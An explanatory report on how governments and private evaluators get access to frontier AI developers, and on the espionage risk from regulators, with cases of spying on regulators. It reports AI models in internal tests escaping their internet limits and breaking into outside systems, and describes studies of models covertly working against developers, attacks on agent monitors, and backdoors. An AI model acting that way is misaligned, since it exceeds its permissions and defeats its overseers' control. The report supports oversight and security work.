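# Government Regulators Inside Frontier AI Developers: Espionage Risk, Pay, Access and Clearance

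## Which government bodies can see inside frontier AI developers?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its model weights and training code matter most to anyone who wants to copy its work. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it, for instance by removing the refusals the developer trained into it. Training code is the software and settings used to produce a model. It contains the developer's methods, so it would help a thief build later models as well as the current one.

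Since 2023, several governments have arranged to find out what frontier AI models can do before the public gets them. A newer idea goes further and would use embedded regulators, meaning government officials who oversee a developer by working inside it or having standing access to its internal systems. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government has one. Officials in Washington and London test models that developers choose to show them, and officials in Brussels can demand access by law. The outsiders who have checked a frontier developer's safety work from inside its offices are employees of private organisations.

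Regulators, government testing institutes and contracted evaluators get access to developers in different ways. A regulator can demand information by law and punish a company that refuses. A government testing institute also employs officials, but it has no such power and sees only what developers agree to show it. A contracted evaluator is a private body whose access rests on an agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines this private work as evaluation that confirms, or adds evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. The distinction matters for espionage because vetting, pay and the penalties for leaking depend on the employer, even when the secret is the same.

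### The American testing centre

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its name has since changed again, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The change follows an order of late September 2026 that has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This section uses the older abbreviation,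 CAISI, because most of the public record on the centre's access predates the change.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, so five developers now participate, all voluntarily. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations to that point, some of them on unreleased models.

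That announcement also contains the best public description of what the testers handle. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses every question on the subject. The officials are therefore working with something more dangerous than the product customers will get. They are not all CAISI staff, since evaluators from across government may take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, also gives regular feedback.

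The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, but NIST gave no detail of how a model gets into one. Classified networks normally have no connection to the open internet, so a developer would have to either run the model on machines already approved for secret work or hand over the weights for installation there. The two arrangements look alike to a tester but carry very different risks of a copy going missing, and the public record does not show which one CAISI uses.

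CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, so the claim deserves some caution, but if they are right, the testing centre is less separate from the political side of government than an organisation chart would suggest.

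### The pre-release review

President Trump created a second American channel, run largely by the security agencies, when he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer with such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with the government to choose those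 partners. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role.

Two features of the order bear on espionage. It makes the government's access "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. An insider is someone with authorised access who could misuse it, or be deceived or coerced into misusing it, and the insider-risk requirement is presumably meant to cover government testers as well as company staff. The order also provides for access to "models" without mentioning weights or training code, so either a login to a model running on the developer's servers or a copy of the model's weights would satisfy the wording.

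The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and events that summer give the label some support. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer rather than try to identify which ones were foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days and argues that the review had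 until then rested on government pressure and on the companies' guess that resisting would be worse for them than complying. After seeing a competitor's models suspended, a developer may not feel very free to decline a voluntary review.

It is hard to say how the review works in practice, because the White House finished the framework in August but kept it unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is also no public definition of a covered model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mainly objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE or MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. This may well be a good idea, but it would let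 more people see unreleased models, although these centres already have secure facilities.

Government access will probably increase in some form. OpenAI has proposed that Congress make CAISI's pre-release evaluation compulsory, but without a power to block release. Anthropic wants a regime closer to aviation safety regulation, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the OpenAI plan clause by clause and found that much of what it needs does not exist yet, including the clearances and data-sharing arrangements that would let evaluators use classified intelligence. A White House group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days from its creation in October 2026 to recommend what the federal government should do about AI risks.

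### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. As a testing institute, it examines frontier models before and after release, but it has no statutory power to compel a developer to hand one over. Its larger budget makes it the better equipped of the two national testers. It lacks jurisdiction over the companies, nearly all of which are American, so its access depends on their goodwill and, increasingly, on the US government's. Read literally, the June directive against Anthropic would have shut out everyone without American citizenship, including British government testers. Conner's list of unanswered questions includes whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

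Unlike those two governments, the European Union has a published law, the AI Act, that lets officials require access to developers' information and models. The Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the job of supervising general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers, or through other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.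 A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights by name, though "other technical means" is arguably broad enough to cover them. "Source code" could plausibly include training code as well as the software that runs the finished model. The Commission must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons for each request, and the article does not provide for stationing an official at a developer.

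RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas they have given CAISI models with the safeguards off. A company has reasons to keep its distance from a body that can fine it. Legal power and access to sensitive material may therefore not go together, and a list of statutes would be a poor guide to which officials a foreign intelligence service would most want to approach.

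### Does any official have standing access?

Based on the public texts, none of the arrangements above gives an official a continuing right to inspect a developer's model weights or read its training code. CAISI and the British institute evaluate particular models, the American review lasts at most 30 days per model, and access under the European power starts with a reasoned request.

The framework that governs the American review is secret, and RUSI noted that there was no public account of what access under the executive order involves. The framework could provide for more than the order does, so a lack of public evidence counts for less than usual. Still, a permanent official presence inside one of these companies would be hard to hide for long, and a testing centre with $10 million a year is not an obvious candidate to staff one. Probably no such post exists yet. It is less certain whether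 government machines have ever held copies of model weights during a test.

### The outsiders already inside

Private evaluators have had more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for an arrangement in which independent evaluators, called embedded evaluators, get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Earlier outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API, which let them see how a model answers but not how the company uses it internally or how well the company monitors the model.

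METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction). The exercise revealed several previously unknown weaknesses.

The second case followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal test got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI for six days to reconstruct how the agents had behaved. Their access was much more limited than the word "embedded" suggests. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data,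 and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

After that episode Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI post saying that the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on what an evaluation needs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights from one point in training. An assessor who can run one on OpenAI's machines is therefore close to the most valuable thing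 the company has, although copying it requires a separate permission.

Apollo will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It gets training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions for this work. METR has two assessments, one on alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and one on monitoring. Both centre on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training. ITPro's breakdown does not link source code to any one of the four assessors, so it is unclear how many will read any, or how much.

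Critics think the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff have a list of approved contacts and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI also redacts confidential material before an assessor publishes.

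Those limits weaken oversight but partly help security, since assessors cannot leak messages from a Slack channel they never see. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on the premises can work under stronger physical controls than remote ones, but are also likely to come across more sensitive information, sometimes by chance.

These assessors work for private organisations, not the government. They cannot compel a developer to do anything, and the developer can narrow their access or stop using them. The same will be true of the auditors due under the White House accord, a voluntary pact that Trump and several AI companies signed in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, a deadline the government negotiated.

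### Where the idea of a resident inspector comes from

Proposals to embed officials at AI developers borrow from industries where government inspectors already work on company premises. Charnock and colleagues' examples include nuclear power, banking, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing. The nuclear and banking inspection programs are the most developed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors, normally at least two, to each operating nuclear power plant. They work there full time, walking the site, reading the operators' logs, and watching maintenance and safety tests. Section 50.70 of the commission's regulations requires the plant's owner to give them rent-free office space and to let them in immediately, with access equivalent to a regular employee's, provided that they identify themselves and follow security and radiation rules. Staff may not spread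 word that an inspector has arrived. The nuclear industry has had a legal duty to provide this kind of access for decades, while in AI "employee-like access" is a chief executive's promise.

Bank examiners have a similarly broad mandate. Federal law directs the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to appoint examiners who can thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Examiners visit smaller banks periodically, but the Comptroller's office has long kept teams at the largest banks all year. These teams read internal reports, meet managers, and see customer records and trading positions that competitors would pay for.

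Both kinds of inspector are government employees with a right of entry that the company cannot negotiate away. An embedded regulator at an AI developer would have the same status and right of entry, while METR's staff have neither. The comparison is weaker for theft. A resident inspector might leak a reactor's security plan, which would be serious, but could not steal the reactor itself. Model weights are a file, so an official with the wrong kind of access could copy all of them.

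## What could a foreign intelligence service learn from a regulator?

A foreign intelligence service that recruited a regulator would probably get test results, release plans and reports of faults in a company's security, all of which regulators handle. Few regulators are likely ever to hold the weights, the most valuable file a frontier developer owns, but the security reports could help someone else steal them.

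A secret's value depends on what a rival state could do with it and how long it stays useful. Good measurements of how quickly AI secrets become outdated are hard to find, so estimates rely mostly on judgement.

### Model weights

Developing a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a thief with the weights avoids nearly all of that. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and concluded that the thief would otherwise need only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about every 750 words, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

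With both, a state could strip the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research without the developer watching. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems high for a theft of weights alone. The British government estimates that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' security. At that pace, a stolen model would probably look dated within a year, unless the thief could also train a successor. It would stay dangerous for longer, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models exist.

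Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. As developers make this harder, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A regulator would normally hold weights only if a developer handed over a copy, and such copies can leak. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes this as accidental exposure. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report* could report no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

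### Training code and know-how

A state with plenty of computing power might prefer the training code to the weights, since the code stays useful after the current model is replaced. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for learning enough about a developer's training methods, data handling and alignment techniques to build a similar model. A state without large numbers of AI chips would gain much less from this knowledge.

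Developers rewrite their software all the time, so a stolen copy would soon differ from the one in use. But a good training method keeps its value until competitors discover it or someone publishes it, which could take months or years, depending on the idea.

Much of a developer's know-how is never written down. Its researchers know which promising ideas failed when they tried them on a large model, and which odd readings during a training run they can safely ignore. A rival who learned this could skip some expensive failures. RAND notes that even the architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights.

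Ordinary testing doesn't require a regulator to see any of this. But the EU's AI Office could ask for source code under its existing powers, and an official who sat in on weekly technical meetings would pick up know-how without asking for it.

An asset's size greatly affects how well a developer can protect it. If a model has about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes 8 bits, or one byte, to store, the file is about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 8,000 seconds. At the same speed, copying a 100-megabyte code base, which is 800 million bits, takes 0.8 seconds.

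| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte of weights | Time to copy 100 megabytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 13 minutes |

At any given transfer speed, the weights take 10,000 times as long to copy as the code. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, a security team has nine days to notice the theft of the weights and 80 seconds to notice the theft of the code. The limit doesn't slow the theft of ideas, because a person can remember them and leave.

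Developers use such limits. Anthropic's report on its security measures lists controls on outgoing bandwidth, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. RAND's experts argued heatedly over how well bandwidth limits work. Some thought a developer could limit the output of systems holding the weights without much disruption to legitimate work, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and very disruptive. Network limits also can't stop someone from walking out with a storage device, so RAND's strictest level includes physical controls against taking large amounts of data out of the room.

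Code also seems easier to leak by accident than model weights, which can take up a terabyte. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly made public the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, though this was product code and not training code.

### Test results and plans

Regulators and government testers produce many of the unpublished results on dangerous capabilities. A rival state that obtained these results would learn what an American model can do before its release and how far behind the state's own models are. The results might also show that a capability is possible, which could persuade the state to fund work on it.

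The details behind a score are more sensitive than the score itself. A tester's records may contain the questions that got a model to give dangerous help, the answers it gave, and the attempts that got past its safeguards. Records from tests of cyber ability could be even more directly useful, because a model that looks for flaws in widely used software may find some that nobody has fixed. Hurel and colleagues, whose work covers private evaluators but excludes government regulators, associate evaluation results with partial access to a model. They associate a developer's threat models, its written accounts of who might misuse a model and how, only with white-box access, which covers a model's internals as well as its answers.

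The headline test results lose most of their value to a foreign intelligence service once the developer publishes them. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that every developer of advanced AI test its models against four categories of risk and publish a summary. A summary would leave out the questions and transcripts, which can stay useful for much longer. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards may work on its successor, and a correct answer about how to make a weapon stays useful indefinitely.

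Plans lose their value faster than anything else on the list. They include release dates, the timing of training runs, new data centres, and models that a company intends to keep to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plan to sell, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't mean to release. A foreign service that knew about such models early would have an advantage until they were announced. It could judge more accurately how far ahead the company was, or choose which systems to attack and when.

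Regulators see some plans because their work depends on advance notice, as the American pre-release review does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested that companies might eventually have to submit a risk assessment before each frontier training run. The largest runs take months, so under that rule officials would know about a model long before it was finished.

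### Why inspection findings are a target in themselves

RAND identified 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories that include stolen credentials, supply chain attacks, physical intrusion and recruiting staff. It warned that a strong defence in one category does not make up for a gap in another. An outside attacker risks discovery with each attempt to find a gap. Inspectors look for the same gaps with the company's cooperation and write them down, so their records could show a foreign intelligence service where to attack.

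A good inspection report contains much of what an attacker would want to know. It separates real weaknesses from suspected ones and probably ranks them by seriousness. If it sets a date for repairs, an attacker can also work out how long each weakness will remain. The report may be only a few pages long, so limits on the volume of outgoing data would not prevent its theft.

Anthropic evidently thinks this kind of information is dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, but Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. It also withheld details of specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, to keep the details out of search engines and AI training data. Anthropic has fixed only some of the weaknesses that METR found in that system.

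Outsiders still need unpublished material to check the company's claims. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied non-public documents, and METR concluded that the company's published report did not adequately support its case. Government officials can also ask directly about sensitive details. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar asked which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach. This is a reasonable question for an overseer to ask, but a complete answer would be very useful to an intruder.

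How long such a finding stays valuable depends on how quickly the company can fix the problem. A software fault may be very valuable one day and worthless the next, once the company has fixed it. A weakness in the layout of a data centre could last for years. RAND expected some of the measures at its highest security level to take years to put in place.

A regulator that inspects every developer also creates aggregation risk, the added danger when one person or office holds the secrets of several companies. A foreign service that obtained all the regulator's reports could compare the developers and attack the one with the weakest defences. It might also find a fault in a supplier that several developers use.

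### Sabotage

Besides stealing a model, someone could tamper with it, which is the danger *AI Integrity* (2026) addresses. Its main concerns are backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and secret loyalties (where a model serves someone's interests without its users knowing). Hurel and colleagues point out that changes to the model itself persist. Such changes affect everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas a user who tricks a model affects one conversation. A backdoor would stay valuable to a foreign service until somebody found it or the developer retired the model, and possibly longer if the developer built its next model from the same weights.

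Planting one directly requires the ability to change the version that customers will use, and a regulator has no obvious need for that. Some evaluators train a model further to see how dangerous it could become, but they can do this on a separate copy that customers never use.

A corrupt official could probably do more damage by misusing the job itself, which wouldn't require access to weights or code. They could hide a bad test result to let an unsafe model through, or exaggerate one to hold up a company that competes with the foreign state's own developers. They could also leak the test questions. Anyone who got those questions into a model's training data could make the model look safer than it was, and the regulator would go on trusting the test.

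### How well do developers protect their weights?

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most discussions of AI security now use. Its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe increasingly capable attackers and the protection needed to stop them.

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
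| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
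| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights not in production use must also be kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that current best practice falls short of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published the first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

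Developers' security seems to have improved, though from a low base. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers broadly at SL3 in 2026 and finds that a few of Anthropic's controls come closer to SL4. Neither judgement comes from an audit, and security varies a good deal between developers. The *International AI Safety Report* found that some had made no public security commitments.

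Company policies don't promise protection against states either. Google DeepMind's framework sets SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The framework recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. Anthropic's 2026 policy also names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's current protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Its August report excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

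A regulator working for a foreign service would be an insider with a state's resources, so security that can stop a disgruntled employee might not stop them. RAND's security levels also measure only how well an organisation protects its model weights, so a developer could reach SL5 and still have a report on its inspection stolen from the regulator's email.

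## Have spies targeted regulators and inspectors before?

Yes, and in the best-documented cases they mostly targeted office computers. In 2025 an American bank regulator found that an intruder had been reading its email, possibly including assessments of weaknesses in banks' computer security. The American government says hackers working for the Chinese state broke into computers at the US Treasury. Russian military intelligence officers travelled to The Hague to break into the wireless network of the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

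Officials who sold or gave away secrets appear less often in the public record, and their cases are harder to interpret. In the best-known case, a former adviser at the US Federal Reserve was acquitted of the espionage charge in February 2026 but convicted of lying to investigators.

### The bank regulator's email

On 11 February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which employs the resident bank examiners, learned of unusual activity involving an administrative account and its employees' mailboxes. The next day it confirmed an intrusion. On 8 April the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a major information security incident, as federal law requires.

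In a letter on 14 April, the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder got in through a service account with administrator privileges. Software uses service accounts for routine jobs, and this one could open other people's mail, so the intruder didn't need to deceive or recruit a bank examiner. The OCC hasn't explained publicly how the intruder took control of the account.

Reports differ on how long the intruder had access. Tech Monitor, relaying Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed sources, dated the access from June 2023 to early 2025, about 20 months. WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* gives May 2024 to February 2025, about nine months. Both give a total of roughly 150,000 emails. The intruder had access to more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banks.

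The OCC admitted that the emails held highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it uses in its examinations. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* reports that they may also have contained details of banks' cyber defences, vulnerability assessments and the content of National Security Letters. The FBI uses those letters to demand customer records in terrorism and espionage investigations, normally in secret. A foreign intelligence service that read one might learn that the FBI was investigating one of its agents. There is no public confirmation that the intruder read any such letter, or of how many vulnerability assessments were in the mailboxes.

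It is also unclear whether the intruder was a spy. The attackers had not been identified when the OCC notified Congress, according to TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach*. A criminal could also have used this material, and Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reported that banks feared both targeted attacks and extortion. Long, undetected access to senior officials' mailboxes looks more like espionage than extortion, but this is weak evidence.

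The banks' reaction may matter more for AI than the theft itself. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused sharing information electronically with the OCC, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had done the same, and a source who said Citi had not. Citi had apparently never routinely emailed the most sensitive material, so it had less to change.

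Many banks first heard of the breach from the press. The OCC wrote to them almost a week after it reported the breach to Congress, and S&P Global found that the slow communication had eroded trust and led some banks to look for other ways to deliver sensitive information. A national bank can't lawfully refuse its examiners access, so the dispute was about how to deliver the information. By contrast, AI developers that share models with the American testing centre do so voluntarily and could stop.

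### The Treasury's sanctions and investment offices

In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 December 2024, the US Treasury blamed a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state for a breach of its systems. China's government denied it. According to the letter, BeyondTrust, a software supplier, told the department on 8 December that someone had stolen a digital key to a cloud service that technicians used to help Treasury staff remotely. Anyone holding the key could override the service's security, take control of an employee's workstation and open the unclassified documents there.

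Over the following weeks, press reports gave more detail about the breach than the Treasury Department has confirmed. The Washington Post reported that the hackers had reached the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs American economic sanctions. CNN reported that they had also reached the staff office of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the interagency body that can recommend blocking a foreign purchase of an American company on security grounds. Bloomberg reported that they had got into more than 400 computers, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's.

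Both offices do regulatory work. The sanctions office decides which foreign companies to cut off from the dollar, and a company or government that knew of a decision in advance could move its money first. The investment committee receives confidential filings from companies about their owners, customers and technology. A foreign service could use these to learn about American companies without hacking them, and could also see what reviewers were asking about purchases by its own country's firms.

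American prosecutors later said the intrusion lasted from roughly September to December 2024, much less time than the one at the OCC. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to the breach and to China's Ministry of State Security. No court has tested the attribution, which rests mainly on intelligence the government has not published.

The Treasury found no sign that the hackers had reached classified systems. This is the best argument in the public record for keeping a regulator's most sensitive work on a separate network, although it's hard to know how much the unclassified documents revealed about the classified work.

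### A theft for profit at the SEC

Intruders also steal regulators' secrets to make money. In 2016 hackers exploited a software flaw in EDGAR, the system through which companies submit filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Companies could submit test filings, and some put real, unpublished earnings figures in them. The hackers copied thousands of these files. Prosecutors also accused them of sending phishing emails to SEC staff and planting malicious software on the agency's computers.

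In a 2019 lawsuit, the SEC accused a ring of traders of using the stolen files to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, making at least $4.1 million in profit. Prosecutors in New Jersey described one trade in which a company uploaded its test filing at 3:32 p.m. and the hackers had a copy six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million worth of shares. The company announced its results at 4:02, and the ring sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

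Prosecutors named a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, and treated the case as fraud, without claiming that any government had ordered it. But a spy could have used the same flaw, and the case shows how valuable a secret can be even when it lasts less than an hour. The release date of an AI model stays secret for weeks or months, and it can also move share prices.

SEC staff found and patched the flaw in 2016 without realising what the intruders had gained from it. The agency learned of the possible trading only in August 2017, and its chairman, Jay Clayton, told the public that September. Clayton now leads the White House group on AI risks.

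### Russian officers outside the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that states have given up their chemical weapons. In April 2018 it was analysing the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, and preparing to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia had an interest in both inquiries because Britain blamed it for the poisoning and the Syrian government was its ally.

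Four Russians arrived on diplomatic passports on 10 April. They rented a car and parked it at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. In the boot was equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and login details, with an antenna hidden under a coat. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped them on 13 April and put them on a plane home. The Dutch government made the case public in October and identified the four as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia's foreign minister called their visit a routine trip.

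There is no public sign that this team obtained anything from the OPCW. The evidence of the attempt is unusually good for an espionage case, because the Dutch seized the equipment and showed photographs of it. One laptop had connected to networks in Malaysia, Switzerland and Brazil. The officers also had onward tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez was doing analysis for the OPCW.

According to an American indictment published the same day, the GRU tried remote hacking first, and sent a team in person when that failed or when the accounts it had captured did not give it enough access. In September 2016 two of the same officers had gone to Lausanne, where the World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference. They allegedly broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting the event and used it to compromise the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official. Colleagues elsewhere then allegedly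 used his login details to enter his organisation's network in Canada.

The Lausanne case is probably the more useful warning for AI regulators, because that operation worked. When officials travel, they use their logins in hotels, outside their well-defended offices. The GRU also wanted to embarrass the anti-doping bodies, which had exposed Russia's state-run doping, and Russian hackers published athletes' medical records that year. A state might target an AI regulator in the same way if the regulator's tests made that state's developers look bad.

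### An offer from a former nuclear regulator

Charles Eccleston, a former Department of Energy employee, moved to the Philippines after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission dismissed him in 2010. In April 2013 he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and asked for $18,800 for a list of more than 5,000 email addresses of American government energy staff. He said he would try China, Iran or Venezuela if the embassy wasn't interested.

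The FBI found out and sent undercover agents who posed as representatives of the embassy's country. Eccleston sold them a thumb drive with about 1,200 addresses for $5,000, though the FBI later established that the addresses were publicly available. He then offered to write emails that would tempt nuclear scientists into clicking a link. He knew which conferences they attended and how an invitation ought to look. In January 2015 he sent such an email to about 80 Department of Energy employees, some of them at laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. The FBI had supplied a harmless link, but Eccleston believed that it carried a virus and that he would be paid about $80,000.

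Philippine authorities detained him in March 2015 and deported him to the United States. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to attempted unauthorised access and damage to a protected computer, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. This proves his offer and his intentions. But no foreign state received anything through him, and everything after the embassy visit was part of an FBI operation, so the case can't show how much damage a real foreign service would have done with his help.

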